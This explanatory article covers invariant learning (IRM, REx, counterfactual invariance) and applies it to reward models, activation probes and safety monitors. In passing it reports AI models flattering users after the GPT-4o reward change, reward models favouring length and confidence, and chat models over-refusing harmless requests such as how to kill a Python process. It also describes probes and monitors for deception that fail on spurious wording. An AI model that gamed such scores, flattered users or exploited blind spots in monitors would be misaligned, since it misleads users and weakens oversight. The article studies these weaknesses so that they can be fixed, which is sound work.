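# What the mixed record of invariant learning implies for reward models, probes and monitors

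## Why a model can be right for the wrong reasons

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to build predictors that keep working when the data change. Its methods take training data from several settings, look for features that have the same relation to the right answer in every setting, and push the predictor to ignore the others. The best known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), appeared in 2019. Most of the early work dealt with images, but the error it addressed, giving the right answer for a reason that stops holding elsewhere, also occurs in the systems that score and supervise language models.

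### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration is a thought experiment that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) took from earlier work. Someone trains a neural network to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

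This failure also happens in practice. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. The top label for cows in an Alpine pasture was "cow", but the top five labels for a photograph taken on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal.

Nothing went wrong with the training as such. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the examples and choose the predictor $f$ with the smallest average error,

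$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input (a picture), $y_i$ its label (cow or camel) and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The formula contains no term for why a feature predicts the label. If grass predicts "cow" well, a predictor that relies on grass gets a low average error, and ERM has no reason to prefer one that relies on the shape of the animal.

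Grass is a spurious feature here because its correlation with the label holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. Although "spurious" can suggest otherwise, the correlation is real, and the background would still help the model classify new pictures from the same farms. It becomes a liability only under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data.

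The usual test of a model hides the problem. Researchers shuffle their examples before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test pictures contain the same mixture of cows and grass as the training pictures. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original samples came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

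Invariant learning keeps that information by dividing the data into environments, also called domains. An environment is a setting the data came from, such as a country, a hospital or a period of time, and it has its own distribution of inputs and labels. Beery and colleagues worked with automatic wildlife cameras fixed in place, so each camera location was an environment with its own background and lighting.

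### The worst environment as the goal

A numerical example shows what dividing the data into environments adds. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Suppose also, for illustration, that camels stand on sand just as often, that both countries supply equally many pictures of each animal, and that the pictures are so blurry that shape alone gives the right answer only 70% of the time. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" then errs on 20% of the pictures from one country and 10% from the other, or 15% of the pool. The shape rule errs on 30% in both countries, so ERM will favour the background. Even if the model can use both clues, and they err independently, it gets the lowest pooled error by following the background whenever the two disagree.

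In a third country, most cattle are pictured on beaches and most camels on grass, and only 10% of the pictures of either animal show its usual background. The background rule gets 90% of these pictures wrong, while the shape rule still gets 30% wrong.

Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal accordingly. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk, the expected error of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The quantity to minimize is the risk in the worst environment,

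$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f),\qquad R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\big],$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments that could matter, including ones nobody has observed. Over the three countries the background rule has a worst-case risk of 0.90 and the shape rule one of 0.30, so the order of merit reverses.

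But training data come only from a smaller set, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. Minimizing the worst risk over that set does not solve the problem, because the background rule errs on at most 20% of pictures in the two training countries and so still beats the shape rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, minimizing the largest training error amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, which is ERM with different weights.

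Comparing the countries does separate the two rules. The accuracy of the background rule changes from 80% to 90%, while that of the shape rule stays the same. IRM tries to use this difference by looking for a representation of the data on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Other methods require other properties to stay constant, and the choice of property matters a good deal.

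The worst-case risk also depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes. If it included a country where people call camels "cows", no predictor could do well in every environment. Defining a worst-case risk therefore requires deciding which changes the predictor should withstand and which would change the right answer. Hardly anyone would dispute that decision for animals in landscapes, but it is much less obvious for texts.

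Domain generalization is the task of learning from several environments to predict well in an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from domain adaptation by the data available during training. In both, the learner gets labelled examples from the training environments. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the usual form, it also gets unlabelled inputs from the test environment, such as beach photographs with no record of which animals they show. In domain generalization, it gets nothing from the test environment, so it must rely on the assumption that what stayed the same across the training environments will stay the same in the next one.

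Both situations occur with language models. A company that already runs a safety filter has plenty of unlabelled traffic from the setting it cares about, so its problem is closer to adaptation. But when a company trains a model against a fixed score, it cannot collect the finished model's answers in advance.

### Reward models

In a text, the presentation (length, format, tone, wording and language) corresponds to the grass, and the substance corresponds to the animal. The substance is whatever the score should depend on, such as correctness, harmfulness or deception. Reward models, probes and monitors all need to distinguish substance from presentation.

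A reward model is a model that scores answers. Developers fit it to human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The procedure as a whole, when people supply the judgements, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set it out, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

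$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training is ERM applied to pairs. It adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which $y_w$ was chosen over $y_l$.

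The formula uses only the gap between two scores, regardless of what caused it. For example, two answers might give the same boiling time for an egg with a soft yolk, one in a single sentence and the other after three paragraphs on the culinary history of the egg. If the judges whose choices went into the training data mostly picked longer answers, perhaps because those were usually more thorough, the reward model can lower its training error by giving longer answers higher scores. If the padding adds one point, the model will predict a 73% chance that a judge prefers the padded answer, even though the cook learns nothing more from it.

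Length is the most studied shortcut of this kind. Ye and colleagues add an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds confident phrasing, which reward models tend to score higher.

Such errors can reach the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the changes weakened the primary reward signal. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone, and pleasing answers are often but not always good.

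A reward model has a problem that the animal classifier does not, because optimizing a language model against its score causes the distribution shift under which the score fails. Training moves the language model's outputs towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas the classifier's predictions do not affect where cows stand.

### Probes and monitors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the linear form as

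$$\hat{y}=g(W h+b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are the only quantities that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The language model itself stays fixed. One much-discussed use is to label a model's statements as honest or deceptive; *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes probing as the most commonly proposed technique for the purpose.

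A probe that scores well shows that the model's activations contain something correlated with the property, which may not be the property itself. Barez and colleagues mention probes for parts of speech, which can succeed by detecting how common a word is, since word frequency correlates with part of speech. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" as an example for probes meant to detect harmful requests. The two sentences differ only in the last word, so a probe that has learned their shared pattern will flag the harmless request too.

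A probe could learn the pattern because researchers often take the harmful requests in its training set from one published collection and the harmless ones from another. Any other difference between the collections, such as how often sentences begin with "How to", then predicts the label about as well as harmfulness does.

A monitor is a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or written reasoning and flags unwanted behaviour. A probe can serve as a monitor. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that reading activations is attractive because the deployed model computes them anyway, so the monitor needs almost no extra computation and can finish before the first word of the reply. Other monitors are language models that read text. Monitors are widely used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its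 GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company monitors for misalignment in all external use in which the model operates tools. For use inside the company, it monitors the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning.

A common mistake for a model is to react to alarming words. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program that has frozen. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) collected 250 such harmless questions in *XSTest*, including where to buy a can of coke, to test whether chat models refuse them. They attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases. A monitor with the same weakness would flag the programmer's question and could miss a dangerous plan worded like a routine memo.

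Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts to the harmless questions, changing as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without them, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. The same problem arises when a score is meant to ignore presentation. A monitor that gives every text the same score is unaffected by wording, but it is useless. The score also needs sensitivity, meaning that it must change when the substance changes.

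### Should the same disappointment be expected?

Ye and colleagues draw the comparison with the cows and camels themselves, treating length and flattery as shortcuts of the same kind as image backgrounds. They name IRM among the earlier remedies. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain generalization methods, including IRM, under equal conditions, carefully tuned ERM (ordinary training) did as well as or better than the methods meant to improve on it. If invariant learning often failed to beat ordinary training on the kind of error it was designed for, should we expect it to do better in reward models, probes and monitors?

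Whether the image results carry over to text depends on why the methods fell short, and text makes some problems easier and others harder. A writer or a language model can reword a request while keeping most of its meaning. This supplies comparisons that image researchers seldom had, since nobody can move a real cow to the beach without changing anything else in the picture. However, Ye and colleagues note that labels for the spurious attributes of preference data are often hard to obtain, and IRM needs at least a division of the data into environments. Length may also be partly relevant to an answer's quality, unlike the grass behind a cow, which is irrelevant to whether the animal is a cow. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward tracks real content, so a reward model that ignored length altogether could ignore some of what makes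 an answer good.

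## Different requirements that go by the name of invariance

Researchers use the word "invariance" for several different requirements, and a feature can meet one and fail another. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) sort the methods into families and point out that these often contradict one another. The finding that invariant learning did no better than ordinary training therefore covers methods with different aims, some of which may have been the wrong choice for the data.

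### Five definitions

Let $X^e$ and $Y^e$ be an input and its label in environment $e$, and let $\Phi(X)$ be the features a model computes from the input before its final layer turns them into a prediction.

One requirement is that the features have the same distribution in every environment:

$$P\big(\Phi(X^{e})\big)=P\big(\Phi(X^{e'})\big)\quad\text{for all } e,e'.$$

If this holds, nobody can tell from the features which country a picture came from. Domain-adversarial training works towards it by training a second network to guess the environment from the features, while adjusting the features so that the guesses are bad. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the covariances of the features. Other methods penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between two environments in the average value of any function $g$ from a chosen family $\mathcal{F}$:

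$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]\big|.$$

With a rich enough family, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Cows may be more common in one country than in another, in which case any feature that reveals the animal also reveals something about the country. To allow for this, some methods require equal feature distributions only within each label:

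$$P\big(\Phi(X^{e})\mid Y^{e}=y\big)=P\big(\Phi(X^{e'})\mid Y^{e'}=y\big).$$

This compares cows with cows and camels with camels.

IRM reverses the roles of features and label. It requires that the same features should lead to the same expected label everywhere:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e}\mid\Phi(X^{e})=h\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h\big]$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both environments. For the usual loss functions this is equivalent to IRM's demand for a single best final classifier. The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, the method of *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). As long as nobody intervenes on the label itself, the distribution of the label given its causes stays the same, however much the causes vary.

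Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), looks only at the size of the errors and requires $R^{e}(f)=R^{e'}(f)$. Its practical version adds the variance of the risks in the $m$ training environments to the ordinary objective:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^{e}(f)+\beta\,\text{Var}\big(R^{1}(f),\dots,R^{m}(f)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ERM. With a large $\beta$, training may increase the error in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the error in the others.

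Counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined for this purpose, concerns single inputs and needs no environments. Someone names an attribute $Z$ that should not affect the prediction, such as the tone of a review. $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything that $Z$ does not affect had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

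$$f\big(X(z)\big)=f\big(X(z')\big)\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change a model's estimate of whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal. But ordinary data contain only one version of each text.

### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with three variables to show how far these requirements differ. It may help to think of $X_1$ as what a student knows, $Y$ as the exam mark, which also depends on luck, and $X_2$ as a hastily copied record of the mark:

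$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1),$$

where $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2=10$ and one with $\sigma^2=20$.

Least-squares regression on both variables gives

$$\hat{Y}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2,$$

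so the weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$, which makes sense while the records are accurate. If a clerk in some new environment enters one million for every student, the predictions will be off by more than 900,000. Arjovsky and colleagues count such changes among those the predictor should withstand, and only $\hat{Y}=X_1$ keeps the worst-case risk finite. So $X_1$ is the right feature and $X_2$ the wrong one.

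The table shows which requirements each variable meets when it is the only feature. For equal risks, the variable is also the prediction itself. The table also includes a predictor that always outputs zero.

| Requirement | $X_1$, the cause | $X_2$, the effect | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal feature distributions | fails (variance 10, then 20) | fails (21, then 41) | passes |
| Equal feature distributions within each label | fails (variance 5, then 10) | passes (1 in both) | passes |
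| Equal expected label given the features | passes (weight 1 in both) | fails (20/21, then 40/41) | passes |
| Equal risks | fails (squared error 10, then 20) | passes (1 in both) | fails (20, then 40) |
| Counterfactual invariance to copying errors | passes | fails | passes |

Matching feature distributions across environments rules out the right feature, students' knowledge, because knowledge varies more in one environment than in the other. It also rules out every weighted sum of knowledge and the record, unless both weights are zero. Matching distributions within each label does more harm. Among students with the same mark, the record has the same distribution in every environment but knowledge does not, so this requirement keeps the effect and rules out the cause.

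Requiring equal risks also favours the wrong feature. The exam involves more luck in one environment, so even the best use of $X_1$ produces unequal errors, while copying the record produces small and equal ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that REx performs poorly when the noise in the label varies across environments, because it cannot distinguish a bad fit from a label that is hard to predict. The paper also proves that, under further assumptions, equal risks are enough to identify the causes of the label when the noise does not vary in this way.

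IRM's requirement selects $X_1$ only because it concerns the average label. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of the prediction errors to match across environments, and $X_1$ would fail that test. Whether a variable satisfies counterfactual invariance depends on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ affected students' knowledge, changing it would change both the mark and the record, so neither variable would satisfy the requirement on its own.

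### When the label rates differ

Arjovsky and colleagues chose an example that suits IRM, and the ranking differs on other data. Suppose a clinic screens retinal photographs for a disease, and one type of damaged blood vessel appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A patient with this damage has a 90% chance of disease if half the patients are ill, but only a 50% chance if a tenth are. The expected label given the feature changes with the disease rate, so the feature fails IRM's requirement even though the model should use it. The feature does pass the test of equal distributions within each label. Wang and Veitch show that IRM generally fails on data of this kind unless one first reweights the environments to a common label rate. They add that people who use IRM often reweight in this way without reporting it.

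Differing label rates are also the main objection to matching features overall. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the labels are positive in the training environment and nine tenths in the test environment. Equal feature distributions force the classifier to give positive answers equally often in both. If it is accurate in training, it says "positive" half the time, so in the test environment it must miss at least 40% of the cases and cannot be right more than 60% of the time. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, apparently a slip.) *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) turns this into a general lower bound,

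$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y)-d_{JS}(\Phi)\big)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the training and test environments, and $d_{JS}$ measures how far apart the two environments are in their labels or in their features. When the labels differ, the bound rises as the features come closer together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match features and minimize training error "fundamentally flawed" in this situation. Even where label rates agree, the requirement can be too strict: *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ordinary training on the source environment alone does better.

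### When longer answers are usually better

The same choice between matching overall and matching within each label arises for a score that is meant to ignore length. Here the groups to compare are long and short answers instead of environments. Suppose half of all answers are good, and length agrees with quality 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 |
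| Bad | 10 | 40 |

A perfect scorer gives every good answer a high score and every bad answer a low one. It therefore gives high scores to the 80% of long answers that are good and the 20% of short answers that are good, which violates independence from length, $f(X)\perp Z$, where $Z$ is length. But among answers of the same quality, its scores don't vary with length, so it satisfies independence from length given quality, $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$.

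Enforcing overall independence on these data would considerably lower accuracy. A scorer that gives only high and low scores would have to give the same number of high scores to each group, although 40 of the long answers are good and only 10 of the short ones are. It would make at least 30 mistakes, so its accuracy could not exceed 70%. A scorer that used only length would reach 80%, but it would fail both conditions, because it would give high scores to the good long answers and low scores to the ten good short ones.

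Research on fairness has long dealt with the same conflict, with race or sex in place of length. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) sets out the correspondence. Overall independence is "demographic parity", independence given the label is "equalized odds", and a third condition, "calibration", requires a given score to imply the same label probabilities in every group, $Y\perp Z\mid f(X)$. Theorems show that the three cannot all hold at once except in unusual cases, such as when the label is equally common in all groups.

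### The direction of causation

Veitch and colleagues prove that which of these conditions a score that ignores $Z$ should satisfy depends on how the data were generated, in particular on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

Film reviews are an example of data in which the label causes the text. The reviewer has an opinion, which the star rating records, and writes the text to express it. The film's genre also affects the text. A score that is counterfactually invariant to genre can use only the part of the text that genre does not affect. In the data, that part is related to genre only through the rating, for instance because fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than fans of horror. Among reviews with the same rating, this relation disappears, so the invariant score is independent of genre given the rating.

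In other cases the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a product review was helpful. Suppose book reviews tend to be cheerful, and people who buy books are also quicker to click "helpful". Tone and helpfulness then have a common cause, but the part of the text that tone does not affect is unrelated to tone, so an invariant score is independent of tone overall. If the association instead arose from how the examples were selected, the condition is again independence given the label, provided that the part of the text affected by tone adds nothing useful once the tone is known.

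Wang and Veitch extend the argument to environments and show that the families of methods disagree because each suits a different causal structure. Requiring features to have the same distribution across environments within each label suits data in which the label causes the input. Requiring the same feature distribution overall suits data like the helpfulness votes. Requiring labels to have the same distribution given the features, which IRM relaxes to the same average, suits inputs that mix causes and effects of the label, as a patient's medical tests do for a disease.

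Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one experiment they changed "the" to "thexxxxx" and altered "a" similarly in some of the reviews, so that the altered words were correlated with the rating. They then switched the alteration on or off and counted how often the predicted rating changed. Because the rating causes the text, the right penalty under the theory is one that compares scores within each rating. With that penalty, only 1.4% of predictions changed. With the overall penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and strong versions of it greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the model predicted a product's category and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. There, the penalty that didn't match the causal structure made the model more sensitive to the adjectives than a model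 with no penalty.

For a reward model, the judge reads the answers before choosing, so the text causes the label. This seems to call for a score that is independent of length overall. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on that argument, but also tries a variant that compares lengths separately among chosen and among rejected answers. The argument works, for example, in the case that Anthis and Veitch call measurement error. Their example is a crime record that depends partly on race because the police are biased, although race has no effect on who commits crimes. If judges like long answers, and good answers are no longer than bad ones, the recorded choices contain the same type of error, and a counterfactually invariant score will be independent of length.

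But the argument assumes that the part of the text unaffected by length is unrelated to length in the data. This seems doubtful for real answers, since a careful writer may both check the facts and explain more. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work, and say that when it fails, their procedure discards more information than it needs to. In the table of 100 answers, for example, the perfect scorer would not react to padding, so it is counterfactually invariant, yet a penalty for overall dependence on length would lower its accuracy towards 70%.

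### Independence without invariance

A score can satisfy the right independence condition and still depend on the attribute. Suppose half of all questions are about cooking and half about law, and that length and quality are unrelated to topic. A scorer gives high scores to long answers about cooking and short answers about law, and low scores to the rest. Long and short answers then get high scores equally often, both overall and among answers of equal quality. But shortening a long answer or padding a short one would always change its score.

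Veitch and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and regard them as roughly the best possible with ordinary data. Fawkes and Evans (2023) are more pessimistic, proving in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a score would change if the attribute changed. The conditions can still be useful in practice, since the penalties did make the models of Veitch and colleagues less sensitive to the attribute. The evidence for this came from altering the texts and checking the predictions, and passing an independence test would not have been enough to show it.

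Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a score can be counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that the attribute affects. This is worrying for text, because a change of tone can affect nearly every word, and if the attribute affects everything the model reads, only a constant score can be invariant. However, the theorem applies only to exact invariance, so it does not rule out a score that changes very little. Text carefully rewritten to preserve its meaning is also arguably one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

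A more direct method is to rewrite each text to produce both versions and require the same score for each. Wang and Veitch prove that this yields the most accurate counterfactually invariant predictor, whichever way causation runs, if the rewrites cover every value of the attribute and never alter anything that matters to the label. They call this method the gold standard but say both conditions are hard to meet. For example, changing the colour is harmless in many pictures, but it can turn a bird into a different species.

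### A score that never changes

A constant score trivially satisfies most of these requirements. Its distribution is the same in every environment, within every label and for every length, and it does not change when someone rewrites the text. It also meets IRM's requirement whenever the average label is the same in all environments. Requiring equal risks rules it out in the three-variable example, where its squared error is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. But a constant score still passes when exactly half the answers are good in every environment, because it is then right half the time in each.

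For this reason invariance methods keep the ordinary training error in their objective, but that does not always prevent the problem. Veitch and colleagues saw it with sentence pairs that the model had to classify by whether the second sentence contradicted the first, followed from it or did neither. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions, so the examples were grouped by label and by whether they contained such words. A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

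Sensitivity therefore needs its own test. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They trained a language model on the pairs where it should not, so that its answers to both prompts would have equal average quality, as scored by a reward model. A reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale, so one version of the method swaps the demographic words in the answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. The researchers tested the remaining pairs separately. They report that the model still adapted its answers when race or gender was relevant, and that differences on the other pairs shrank without a loss of overall quality.

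## How invariant risk minimization works and how its penalty can be satisfied wrongly

IRM requires the same features to lead to the same expected label in every environment. To train a network this way, Arjovsky and colleagues turned the requirement into a penalty that a computer can calculate from data and reduce in small steps. The result, IRMv1, is the form of IRM that researchers typically use. It is much weaker than the original requirement, and a predictor can satisfy it perfectly while relying heavily on a spurious feature.

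### From a constraint to a penalty

With $\Phi$ again standing for the representation and $w$ for the final classifier applied to it, the original problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sum is the ordinary training error. The constraint means that, with the features held fixed, no other final layer would do better in any training environment. If the features include the background of a cow picture, the best final layer for the country where 90% of cows are on grass puts more weight on grass than the best one for the country where 80% are. No single final layer is then best in both countries.

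This is a two-level problem, because checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is allowed requires solving a separate training problem in each environment. Training a network changes $\Phi$ thousands of times, and the check would have to be repeated after each change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty $\lambda\cdot D(w,\Phi,e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. When $\lambda=0$, the objective is the same as ERM's.

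An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier. For a linear classifier and squared error, that classifier has a formula,

$$w^{e}_{\Phi}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big].$$

The student example shows why the distance is a bad penalty. Suppose the representation leaves a student's knowledge unchanged and multiplies the copied record of the mark by $c$, while $w$ uses knowledge alone. The ideal value of $c$ is 0. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$, regression on both variables gives the unscaled record a weight of 10/11, so the scaled record gets a weight of $10/(11c)$. The squared distance is then about 83 at $c=0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c=0.01$, and it falls to zero only at $c=0$. Training that reduces this penalty in small steps would move $c$ away from 0.

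The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiplied it out:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^{\top}\big]w-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\Big\|^2.$$

This is also zero exactly when $w$ is the best linear classifier for the environment. In the example it equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c=0$.

One loophole remained. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier leaves all predictions the same but cuts $D_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter, and repeating the trick brings it as close to zero as one likes. The remedy is to fix $w$ and train only $\Phi$, which can absorb any change that $w$ would have made. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the fixed classifier can be a single number, which they set to 1. The output of $\Phi$ is then the prediction itself, and $D_{\text{lin}}$ becomes the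 square of a derivative that exists for other loss functions as well. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The penalty is positive if multiplying all the model's outputs by a factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in some environment. In that environment, the model is too cautious or too confident. A predictor that uses only the background can't have the right confidence in both countries.

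Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a linear classifier weakens the invariance requirement. For example, a representation that always outputs zero has no penalty. They expected the ordinary error term to rule out that case, but left open whether other bad predictors could have both low error and a low penalty.

### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, with colour in the role of the grass. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Next they coloured each digit red or green according to its new label, but swapped the colour 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label at most 75% of the time in every environment, whereas colour alone predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training and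 10% in the test.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50, bringing it fairly close to that of a network trained without the colours.

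The comparison favoured IRM, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the settings for ERM were arbitrary, while those for IRM came from a random search that kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across all environments, including the test environment. This is called oracle selection because it uses test data that a real user would not have. Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks with random settings. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM overall, so selection doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the network with the best IRMv1 objective on the training environments did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

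### The same problem with two bits

Kamath and colleagues also reduced Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to solve exactly. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One input, $X_1$, stands for the shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The other, $X_2$, stands for the colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$. An environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta)$. The loss is half the squared error, so a predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5.

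The original experiment corresponds to training on (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). ERM then follows the colour, so when the colour reverses in (0.25, 0.9), it is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985. Full IRM, with no restriction on the classifier, outputs $0.5X_1$ and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. IRM with a linear classifier, the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, finds the same predictor.

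Kamath and colleagues then changed the training environments to (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). Shape is now the better clue in both, so the problem should be easier.

| | ERM | Full IRM | IRM, linear classifier | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour both indicate $+1$ | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Output when shape indicates $+1$, colour $-1$ | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
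| Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Loss in the test, (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

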